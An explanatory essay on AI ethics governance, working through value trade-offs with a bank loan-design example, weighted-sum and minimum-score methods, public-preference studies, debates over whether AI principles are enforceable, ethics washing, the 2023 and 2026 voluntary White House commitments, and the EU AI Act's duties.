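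Petersen prefers the remaining answer, which is to accept that sometimes neither option is morally better, and to choose through a democratic process that hears the people affected. The process cannot find a better option when there isn't one, but it can still give the losing side a fair hearing. Petersen also allows that tossing a coin might sometimes be acceptable.

### Values without a common scale

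Two values are incommensurable if no common scale measures both. A bank can count the days an appeal takes and the share of applicants who understand its letters, but nothing determines how many days a percentage point of understanding is worth.

*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) traces this idea through three philosophers. Isaiah Berlin argued that many central human values are incommensurable, and that some conflicts between them cannot be resolved without real loss. Joseph Raz pointed out that people may still be able to compare options without a common scale. For example, gaining an appeals process where none existed plainly outweighs making a letter slightly duller. Ruth Chang added that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are roughly comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

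A small improvement can show whether two options are equal or on a par. Suppose the bank's managers are torn between two designs, and someone then makes one slightly faster. If the designs had been equal, the faster one would now be better. If the managers are still torn, and reasonably so, the designs were probably on a par.

### Three designs and several methods

In this invented example, the bank can afford one of three designs for its loan system. Design A has thorough records, documentation and explanations, but applicants struggle with its long letters and forms. Design B is a very simple app that reveals little about the model. Design C is fairly good on every criterion. Assessors score each design from 0 to 10.

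| Design | Accountability | Transparency | Explainability | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The least controversial method is to discard any design that another beats on every criterion. The bank only has to compare designs on one criterion at a time, so the method works even if the criteria are incommensurable. The bank would discard a fourth design that scored 6, 5, 5 and 5, because C beats it on all four criteria. But the method usually only shortens the list, and here it eliminates none of the three designs, because each beats each of the others on at least one criterion.

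The bank can rank the values by importance, choose the design that scores best on the first, and use the next only to break ties. B wins if usability comes first, and A wins otherwise. The drawback is that lower-ranked values rarely affect the choice. With usability first, B would beat even a design that scored 8.9 on usability and 10 on everything else.

*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers may let a value dominate because it is cheap or easy to implement. Petersen found no detailed ranking of values for AI by any scholar or organisation. The closest was a 2020 European Commission document that describes AI as a means to human flourishing, progress and innovation. The document doesn't help when accuracy conflicts with transparency, because both rank below those aims.

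A weighted sum lets every criterion count. The bank gives each criterion j a weight w<sub>j</sub>, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplies it by design i's score on that criterion, x<sub>ij</sub>. The total is

$$S_i = \sum_j w_j x_{ij}$$

With equal weights, A wins with 7.5, ahead of C with 6.25 and B with 5.75. Now let usability have weight u and let the other three criteria share the rest equally. B overtakes A when

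$$\frac{6+4+4}{3}(1-u) + 9u > \frac{8+9+9}{3}(1-u) + 4u$$

which simplifies to 5u > 4(1 − u), or u > 4/9. The bank therefore doesn't need to agree on an exact weight for usability, only on whether it is above or below about 44 percent.

C never has the highest total, whatever the weights. Averaging the scores of A and B gives 7, 6.5, 6.5 and 6.5, which equals C's score on accountability and beats it on the other three criteria. If any of those three has some weight, C's total is below the average of the other two totals, so at least one of them is higher than C's. If accountability has all the weight, A beats C by 8 to 7.

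A weighted sum can therefore never select the compromise many people would consider sensible. It lets excellent documentation make up for letters that applicants cannot use, much as the averages in VDE SPEC 90012 do.

A minimum score prevents this. If the bank requires at least 5 on every criterion, A fails on usability, B fails on transparency and explainability, and only C remains. But somebody has to justify choosing 5, because a minimum of 4 would admit all three designs and a minimum of 7 would admit none. A minimum also rules out a design that falls just short on one criterion, however well it scores on the others.

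Equal weights and a uniform minimum both treat the four criteria alike, but one leads to design A and the other to design C. The choice of method therefore matters as much here as the choice of values. A manager who already prefers one design could look for a method that favors it, so the bank should choose its method before anyone sees the scores.

### Combining limits and weights

*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* combines minimum requirements with weighted scores. Axiology is the philosophical study of value, and multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria. The framework treats dignity, justice, autonomy and privacy as intrinsic values, which matter for their own sake. Decision-makers first exclude any option that fails to meet the minimum for any of these values. They then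 weight the remaining considerations with stakeholders, add up each option's weighted scores and test how much the weights would have to change for another option to win.

The framework's main example compares two invented diagnostic systems on a scale from 1 to 4. The more accurate system scores 4 on accuracy and 2 on both privacy and fairness, while the more private system scores 3 on accuracy and 4 on the other two. If accuracy has weight w and the other two criteria share the rest, the weighted totals are 2 + 2w for the accurate system and 4 − w for the private one. The accurate system therefore scores higher only when w is more than two thirds. This happens in only one of five clinical settings, the emergency department, where the totals are 3.4 and 3.3.

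That narrow win depends on how the scale is numbered. The framework describes its scores as ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 3, but not by any fixed amount. Assessors could therefore renumber the two lowest levels from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1 without changing the order of the levels or their judgment of either system. The accurate system's total in the emergency department would then fall to 3.1, and the private system would win with 3.3.

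The example also sets no minimum for privacy, even though the framework counts privacy as an intrinsic value. The formula requires only that intrinsic values have a weight above zero, which a weight of 0.001 would satisfy. The protection therefore has to come from the minimums, which stakeholders still have to agree on. The paper warns of false precision and presents the method as support for deliberation, not as a way to calculate the right answer.

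### Deliberation with conditions

Deliberation requires time, relevant facts and the presence of the people affected. It can produce reasons that others can examine later, though it doesn't guarantee agreement. Sanderson and colleagues draw on medical ethics for six conditions that a trade-off should meet. The bank could apply these conditions to a proposal to keep its model's exact weights secret so that applicants can't game the model.

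1. Is there a stronger justification for preventing gaming than for publishing the weights?
2. Does secrecy have a realistic chance of preventing it?
3. Is there no morally preferable alternative, such as using inputs that are harder to manipulate?
4. Does the bank hide as little as possible?
5. Does it limit the harm, for instance by showing the weights to an auditor?
6. Does it treat everyone affected impartially, without tipping off favoured customers?

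The bank might be able to use these conditions to justify hiding the weights, but they still leave a lot to judgement. Suppose a redesigned form saves 950 applicants a minute each but makes applying much harder for 50 people with poor eyesight. Developers who want the greatest total benefit might approve it, while those who give priority to the worst-off would not. Sanderson and colleagues recommend looking for conflicts at the start of a project and recording the reasons for each trade-off. A forum can then question those reasons, although recording them does not make the decision right.

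People's professions also affect what they notice. When Prégent and Grinbaum piloted their AI ethics training in eleven sessions in 2026, participants with a legal background quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with robustness and safety. Some disagreements persisted after discussion. Reviewers often wanted to adopt dozens of safeguards, so the trainers set a limit of eight, which forced reviewers to prioritize. These observations are informal, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

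### What people choose

Members of the public can also help set the weights. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury of 18 people spent five days hearing expert witnesses and deliberating. The jurors then chose between three hypothetical systems, in which more accuracy always meant less explanation.

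| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical scenarios, jurors mostly cared about getting the right result. One group compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, jurors doubted there was a single best candidate, and they thought feedback could help people with their next application. Many also worried about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice.

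Loan decisions seem closer to recruitment than to stroke diagnosis, because a refused applicant can use the reasons to correct her record or improve her chances. But the juries did not consider loans, and the contrast between medicine and the other fields may partly reflect who testified. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, whereas the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice spoke as users of the systems, not as people affected by the systems' decisions.

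In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues surveyed 2,475 people in seven studies in the United States and Britain. On average, participants rated explainability as more than moderately important, and rated it higher when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. When they had to trade explainability off against accuracy, they tended to favour accuracy, again more strongly in these cases.

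This is less contradictory than it sounds, since people have reason to want both a correct decision and an explanation when the stakes are high. The effect of stakes on the trade-off was also tiny (d = 0.06) in the largest study, where each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. The researchers acknowledge that defining accuracy in terms of fewer mistakes may have biased the answers. The endpoints of the scale were also extreme: a completely accurate system with no explanation and a completely explainable one with no accuracy.

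Organisations could exploit this preference by claiming a trade-off that doesn't exist. Nussberger and colleagues mention officials who blamed a "very complex algorithm" after Covid-19 vaccines went to administrators before frontline health workers. The algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

In a German survey covering more values, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021, *AI-Ethics by Design*) asked 1,099 people to rate eight versions of a system for detecting tax fraud, each meeting some of seven principles but not others. From the ratings, they calculated how much each principle raised approval on a seven-point scale. Accountability added 0.80 points, fairness, security and privacy 0.66 each, accuracy 0.64 and explainability 0.57. Letting the system work without human supervision added the least, 0.32.

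If these figures are used as weights in a sum, accountability gets about 19 percent of the total and explainability about 13 percent. But the figures are averages across five different groups of respondents. The largest group, 31 percent, considered all the principles important, while 24 percent hardly cared about any of them. Another 14 percent cared mainly about keeping a human in control. The researchers also excluded 104 people who gave every version the same rating. Counting them as indifferent would raise the group that hardly cared about any principle to about 31 percent.

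In this survey, "accountability" meant that the tax authority would bear full responsibility for any damage from false accusations. This is closer to liability than to answering questions before a forum. Neither the juries nor the surveys tested usability, so they don't show how much weight the public would give it against the other criteria.

### Whether public preference settles the question

There are good reasons to ask the public. Whittlestone and colleagues argue that weighing costs and benefits is not enough, because the numbers often rest on unstated value judgements, and that the people affected need a say. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, find that public bodies, experts and private companies prioritise different principles, and that these differences influence the overall debate. A bank that sets the weights alone will probably favour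 its own priorities.

But as Victor and Bélisle-Pipon note in their review, what people value is not necessarily what they ought to value. Petersen makes a similar point about slavery, which many people once considered morally acceptable. Majorities may also care too little about a protection that few of them expect to need. If most applicants get their loans, most may be happy to give up explanations for a slightly faster decision, which would harm those whom the bank wrongly refuses. Jurors who imagine being refused might take this harm more seriously than customers who already have their money.

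Public preferences are therefore better evidence for how to weight the criteria than for what minimum each must meet. A bank can use them to help decide whether to spend more on short letters or detailed ones, but not to justify giving a refused applicant no reason at all.

### Avoiding the conflict

Sometimes nobody has to choose between the criteria. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon describe systems with adjustable settings, which let people with different priorities each get what they want. For example, a bank could let applicants choose between a short letter and the full notice. Adjustable settings don't help when one person wants two things that the system cannot provide together.

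Procedures can also remove the need to choose between criteria when people want explanations only to hold someone accountable. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, make this argument from their experience building Sepsis Watch. The system uses deep learning to predict which emergency patients at Duke University's hospital will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

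The model analyses each patient's electronic health record. If it predicts a high risk, the patient appears on a tablet that a nurse checks regularly. The nurse phones the responsible physician, who decides whether the patient needs treatment. If so, the nurse follows the case until the recommended treatment is complete.

The developers gave interpretability low priority, partly because doctors do not fully understand why sepsis develops or agree on how to define it. They relied instead on rigorous documentation, tests on the hospital's own patients, respect for physicians' judgement and continuing feedback from staff. They compared the model to a blood test. Most doctors could not explain exactly how the laboratory produces the result, but they know how often the test is wrong, and regulators check that it is reliable.

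The case makes it plausible that a hospital can establish accountability around an opaque model. It is weaker evidence that this works as well as an interpretable model would, because the team was describing its own system and had no interpretable version for comparison. Procedures also need someone to enforce them. Even if a nurse and a physician follow every step, no one may have to answer for a model that misses patients.

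The approach is harder to apply to loans. A hospital can follow patients whom the model rated as low-risk and see whether they become ill. A bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, so it cannot check its refusals this way. The bank also cannot examine the applicant as a physician examines a patient. It depends on her to spot the stray phone bill, which she can do only if the bank tells her why it refused her.

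Better procedures cannot answer every objection. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon point out that in some cases people may want transparency for its own sake, because understanding a system that affects them is a matter of dignity. On this view, a bank owes a loan applicant its reasons for refusing her even if an ombudsman reviews every refusal and quietly corrects all the mistakes. Otherwise, she could get her loan without ever learning that the bank had wrongly judged that she does not pay her bills.

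## Why critics say principles cannot enforce themselves, and how defenders reply

Suppose the bank accepts that it owes refused applicants its reasons and publishes the principle "We explain our decisions." If it still sends letters without reasons, applicants have nobody to complain to and the bank faces no penalty. Critics of AI ethics think most published principles leave people in this position. Defenders largely agree that principles need outside enforcement, but they think principles help to bring it about, while many critics think principles get in its way.

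### What medicine has that AI development lacks

Many AI principles come from medical ethics, where they have shaped training and policy for decades. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) doubted that they would work as well in AI. He argued that AI development lacks four things medicine has: common aims and fiduciary duties, professional norms, proven methods of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

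A fiduciary duty obliges someone to put another person's interests first. Doctors owe this duty to their patients, and even when they disagree about treatment, they are supposed to want the patient to get better. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. The bank's managers owe their main duties to its shareholders, so a developer who wants a fuller refusal letter has to argue for it against colleagues whose job is to cut costs. Hospitals also have budgets, and private companies develop many new treatments, but Mittelstadt replies that they do so under strict rules that stop them from sacrificing patients to profit.

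Little has changed on this point since 2019. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade cite the letter in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, their study of ethics washing. Developers may take on stronger duties when their systems enter a field that already has patients, as Nolla Health did in Utah. But the state demanded those duties, and they did not come from any common aim among developers.

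Medicine also has a long history of learning from its scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many fields with different traditions. They may never find out whom their decisions hurt; whoever set the bank's limit at 10 percent, for example, will probably never meet the woman it excluded.

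Defenders of principles have a good reply, which is that principles help create professional norms. "Do no harm" is too broad to determine what a surgeon should do, but it influences what surgeons notice and what they would be ashamed to do in front of colleagues. Doctors once assumed that "doctor knows best", and the principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped change that. A doctor who believes in the principle makes sure the patient understands an operation, while one who doesn't may just get the consent form signed. Likewise, developers who believe in explainability might follow the spirit of a rule about refusal letters, while others would do the minimum and resent the paperwork.

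Mittelstadt's history of medicine partly supports this reply. The United States passed the National Research Act in 1974, four years before the Belmont Report, so medicine is evidence that principles can work alongside law, but it offers little evidence of how they work without it. AI developers have adopted some shared practices since 2019, such as publishing model cards and system cards, but a company can drop a practice whenever it likes, as OpenAI did when it stopped naming its provider of computing power.

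The third gap, in methods, has narrowed the most, at least formally. Mittelstadt wrote that medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents for applying principles to cases, whereas researchers had tried most methods for AI only in universities. Companies can now use IEEE 7000 or a grading scheme based on VCIO, and some have obtained certificates. But Mittelstadt wrote that AI lacked "proven" methods, and evidence that certified systems treat people better is still missing.

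As for accountability, a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. The main professional bodies in computing can expel a member, but an expelled engineer can carry on working, because most countries still require no licence to write software. The law has moved much further, above all in the EU, where the AI Act attaches fines to some duties that earlier guidelines only recommended.

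Mittelstadt allowed that principles could count as a success if they led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data is used. The AI Act, which grew partly out of the expert group's 2019 guidelines, meets that standard only in part because it creates no fiduciary duty. It is still a better result than the critics of 2019 had reason to expect.

### Principles that nobody can break

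Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further than Mittelstadt and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Munn considers them meaningless because a company can define words such as "fairness" to fit the products it already planned to sell. One declaration asks AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but the computing behind AI adds to carbon emissions that harm many of them. Oil and gas companies present their use of AI as contributing to sustainability.

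In 2026 Raphael Max argued that a normative concept is useful only if it is determinate enough to support criticism, so that people can say what would satisfy it and what would fail it. Max adds that it must also deal with trade-offs, and not imply that an organisation can maximise every value at once.

If the bank declares that its lending is transparent, critics can call its conduct bad but cannot use a refusal letter to show that it broke its word, since the bank can always point to some document on its website. If the bank had promised to name two entries every time, a single letter that named fewer would be proof. Max adds that even a clear norm is incomplete if its supporters ignore what is feasible and how people will respond to it, for instance by choosing a convenient explanation method.

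*In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) replies to Munn that a concept can be useful even when people disagree about its definition. For example, people who define privacy differently still agree on many violations of it. Guidelines can build on existing law such as the GDPR, or apply the strictest reasonable definition.

Lundgren also thinks some vagueness is useful. If two groups of borrowers repay at different rates and the bank's model is imperfect, the model mathematically cannot satisfy every sensible measure of fairness, and the best measure may depend on the setting. A general guideline should therefore require each developer to choose a measure, act on it and publish the choice, rather than set one measure for everyone. The guideline only has to let someone who is not an ethicist determine whether a developer has met a requirement. Lundgren reads Munn as assuming that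 it must also supply a technical design, and disagrees.

This is a good answer to the claim that principles cannot be made concrete, but some of Lundgren's examples are still vague. They come mainly from a set of more than 70 requirements that Lundgren helped write. One requires developers to ensure that explainability and performance are "appropriately balanced" for the context. By Max's standard, that is nearly as hard to break as the principle behind it. The duty to publish a choice is much better, since anyone can see whether the bank has published it.

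Publishing the choice still may not help the person it affects. Lundgren suggests that users who know what a company has chosen can decide whether they want its product, but admits that this works less well where companies are all alike. The refused applicant, however, is not a user of the bank's model, and another bank may rely on the same credit record.

### Ethics in place of law

Munn's charge that principles are toothless draws on two earlier criticisms. Thilo Hagendorff surveyed 22 sets of guidelines and concluded, in Munn's summary, that they lack any means of enforcement and that economic incentives easily override them. Anaïs Rességuier and Rowena Rodrigues argue instead that AI ethics has no teeth because people use it as a substitute for regulation, which it was never meant to be. On their account, a principle that carries no penalty is a problem only when it is offered where people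 need a law.

Companies have a motive to encourage that mistake. Mittelstadt points out that signing a code without enforceable duties costs them nothing and can improve their reputation at once. Signing one also gives politicians a reason to delay legislation. Critics call this ethics washing, which means using ethical statements or bodies to look responsible or forestall regulation without changing conduct.

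Lundgren concedes that guidelines have no force on their own, but says this shows a need for enforcement and is no objection to guidelines. Regulators can turn guidelines into standards and then into law, and a company can make a legally binding announcement that it follows a particular code. Lundgren's example of enforcement that relies partly on the market is the CE mark, which manufacturers use to self-certify that a product meets EU requirements. But this example supports the critics more than it supports Lundgren, because EU law makes the mark compulsory for many products and lets authorities punish its misuse.

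Munn calls principles "isolated" because they sit inside an industry and an education system that mostly ignore them. Munn cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone agreed that ethics was important but said their development work did not take it into account. A survey of 12 Australian university curricula found that they covered professional conduct but not the wider effects of technology on society. Lundgren answers that some guidelines require companies to establish a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior". However, companies with a bad culture are the least likely to follow that requirement.

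Munn's most sweeping claim is that principles are dangerous because they divert money and expertise from better work, such as audits, documentation of datasets and enforcement. Munn gives no estimate of how much they divert. Lundgren objects that these alternatives are already in the guidelines, and that 73 of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed include transparency. That is true, but it does not answer Munn's main complaint that nothing happens to a company that endorses transparency and then ignores it.

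The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 that disgust with ethics washing was turning into "ethics bashing", in which people dismiss moral philosophy itself as a corporate façade. Her warning is fair, because anyone who accuses the bank of ethics washing needs a view of what it should have done. Similarly, a legislator drafting a law on loan refusals has to decide what banks owe the people they refuse. Setting a penalty does not settle these ethical questions.

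Munn and Lundgren both want enforcement, although their titles suggest less agreement. They disagree mainly about a factual question, whether principles delay laws or help bring them about. The EU's experience favours the defenders, since the guidelines gave legislators a shared vocabulary and a starting point. The United States has so far relied much more on voluntary commitments, and its experience is less encouraging.

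### Whether a code changes decisions

Enforcement would matter less if principles influenced people without sanctions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional bodies in computing.

They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. In each of 11 situations, everyone then chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one situation, the choice was whether to copy code to a personal drive to finish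 the work at home.

The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal and concerned software that evades a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics were willing to write the software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

The experiment is weaker evidence than critics sometimes suggest. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the researchers compared a detailed code with a general appeal, rather than with no mention of ethics. The groups were also small. On one question about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular option, compared with 50 percent of the others. With 11 questions, a gap of that size can easily arise by chance, but it could also be a real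 effect. People's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what they would do at work.

Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more than reading the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal was willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Perhaps people learn more from a story about consequences than from a rule, although students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

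Studies of codes of ethics in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite several that found people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues, which Mittelstadt relies on, may explain the difference. As Mittelstadt reports it, the mere existence of a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect when organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them. This finding supports both the critics' argument about sanctions and the defenders' argument about culture.

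### How to recognise a symbolic ethics office

Companies often respond to this problem by appointing people to apply their principles. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on hard questions under its AI principles, such as the use of facial recognition. The members were unpaid and were to meet four times a year, and Google's developers were free to ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days because people inside and outside the company objected to its membership.

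The council never began work, so the evidence against it comes from its design. Biddle and colleagues use it as an example of a symbolic ethics office, one that advertises ethical values without promoting them in practice. They define ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in line with it. Their definition rests on conduct alone because outsiders can observe what a company does but not what it intends.

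Their test is whether the office has power. Following a theory of organisations from 1971, they say an office has power if it

- copes with uncertainties that affect the rest of the organisation,
- would be hard to replace, and
- is central, meaning that other departments' work would soon suffer if it closed.

An investigator can ask whether an ethics office may stop a project or demand changes, whether it has ever done so, and whether other departments comply. Suppose a bank has such an office. The office is symbolic if the bank could close it and still launch its new loan model as planned. Evidence that it has power would be that last year it held back a model until applicants could dispute entries in their records.

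Several technology companies have shut such offices after advertising them, apparently without much disruption, which suggests the offices had little power. Biddle and colleagues think an office is likely to gain power only under pressure from customers, government, or people the company needs to keep, such as major investors or engineers with scarce skills. They admit that all three kinds of pressure are hard to sustain.

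Even an office with power can fail. It may be too small for the company it oversees, it may waive its own rules when a deadline is close, or managers may use it to cover up misconduct. Biddle and colleagues describe all three cases and accept that a company with such an office can still be ethics washing. They therefore also ask about the office's budget, who can dismiss its members and whether employees may criticise the company in public.

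Outsiders rarely know the answers. Biddle and colleagues argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer questions about it, and that silence or a form letter is a reason to suspect ethics washing. This seems right. They also treat detailed, favourable information as good reason to believe an office is genuine, but that depends largely on the kind of information. The people who wrote the principles can also write fluent answers about them, so the record of a project the office stopped would be far more convincing.

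### What companies did with their 2023 promises

The best test of voluntary commitments so far is the set of eight that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023, which Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to check their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft, and report publicly on what the models can and cannot do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic at 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13 percent.

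Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the individual companies' scores average 17.) Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the next lowest, 34 percent. But all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities.

A low score means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Some high scores are weak evidence too. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got full marks because they made no models that produce either. The study also did not compare conduct before and after the promises, so even OpenAI's score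 does not show that the commitments changed anything.

The wording caused much of the difficulty. The companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children" without saying what would be enough. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two researchers scored every item independently and disagreed on about a quarter. A company has little to fear from being accused of breaking a commitment if careful readers of the same documents disagree that often about whether it did.

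The voluntary commitments were meant to last until regulation covering the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed binding requirements, while the commitments remained. One can credit them with surviving a change of government, but these temporary measures also outlasted some of the binding rules that accompanied them, much as Munn and other critics feared.

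Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, fit each company's actual business, and let the public check compliance. For example, a company could publish a report after six months on what it had done about each promise.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (listed as xAI in some reports) signed the accord, agreeing to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

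The Accord at first contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Standards for the internal controls and reviews by the boards are to follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

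There is no penalty for missing these dates. Faisal says so directly, and Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the Accord "nonbinding".

The deadline is still an improvement on 2023, because anyone will be able to tell without a scoring scheme whether each of the six companies has an outside auditor on 1 January. But the companies will have to hire auditors before the standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors may at first have little to check against. The companies will also choose the auditors themselves.

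Biddle and colleagues' questions apply here almost unchanged. It matters whether the new internal teams can delay a release, whether the auditors may publish their findings, and what happens when a company disagrees with them. A team would satisfy the December deadline even if it could only write memos and had no power to stop a launch.

The companies do have one reason to take the Accord seriously. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation. A company that ignores its auditor risks bringing on the law it hoped to avoid if that threat is credible, but otherwise a company that misses the deadline faces only bad publicity in the first week of January.

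## What happens when law attaches penalties to the principles

The companies that signed the Accord risk little more than embarrassment if they break it. Under other arrangements, a company can lose money, a contract or the right to sell its product. The table compares four common ones.

### Four routes from a principle to a penalty

| Route | Who detects a breach | Who judges it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
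| A public promise, enforced by deception law | Customers, competitors, journalists or the regulator | In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a court | Usually an order to stop, then fines for breaking the order |
| A condition of purchase | The buyer | The buyer, then a court if the supplier objects | Withheld payment or a lost contract |
| A standard or certificate | An auditor | The certification body | Loss of the certificate |
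| A statute | A regulator, often after a complaint | The regulator or a court | Fines, or an order to change or withdraw the system |

A company's promises about its AI can become enforceable without any new law on AI. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can act when a company makes a specific claim it cannot support. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of advertising its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias without adequate evidence. IntelliVision had also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The company agreed not to make such claims without proper testing. It paid no fine, because the FTC can usually fine a company for deception only if the company breaks an existing order or rule.

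This kind of enforcement works best against specific promises, so a careful lawyer would advise the supplier of the bank's model to promise less. The FTC can also change its mind. In December 2025 it cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and cited the Trump administration's AI policy.

Buyers can demand more than the law requires. Amsterdam's 2020 standard contract terms for algorithms require suppliers to give the city enough information to explain decisions to residents and to have the system audited. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier pays to remove the model. Purchasing conditions therefore enforce whatever values the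 buyer holds. The bank could insist on a model that gives reasons for refusals, but if it buys a cheaper one that doesn't, the applicant has no contract to enforce.

Losing a certificate matters only if a customer, an insurer or a law requires it. The EU's AI Act gives technical standards more force by presuming that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it follows the relevant harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The maker of a credit-scoring model like the bank's still assesses its own compliance. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones currently fall within the scope of outside assessment bodies, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

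### What the AI Act took from the guidelines

Most of the expert group's seven requirements of 2019 have a counterpart among the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Human oversight became Article 14, robustness became Article 15, and data governance became Article 10, which also makes developers look for bias in their data. Transparency became several duties, owed to different people:

- The developer of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and must supply clear instructions that state its accuracy and known limits (Article 13).
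- An organisation that uses such a system in decisions about people must tell them so (Article 26).
- Developers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it (Article 50).
- Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on (Article 53).

The applicant would therefore learn that a model had assessed her, but only the bank would receive the instructions and the error rates. Article 86 adds the right to an explanation of an individual decision.

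The rules on accountability are more scattered. Developers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. Organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Before using such a system to score people's creditworthiness, a bank must also assess the effects on their fundamental rights. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority, which for a bank is normally its financial supervisor.

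Compensation is the main thing missing. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they provide compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they don't cover a wrongly refused loan. Societal and environmental well-being, another of the seven requirements, is mostly left to voluntary codes that the law encourages, although developers of general-purpose models must document the models' energy use.

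No article of the Act is devoted to usability, but the Act requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". It also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. This is weaker than requiring evidence that overseers catch the system's errors, and the experiments on explanations suggest that overseers often miss them.

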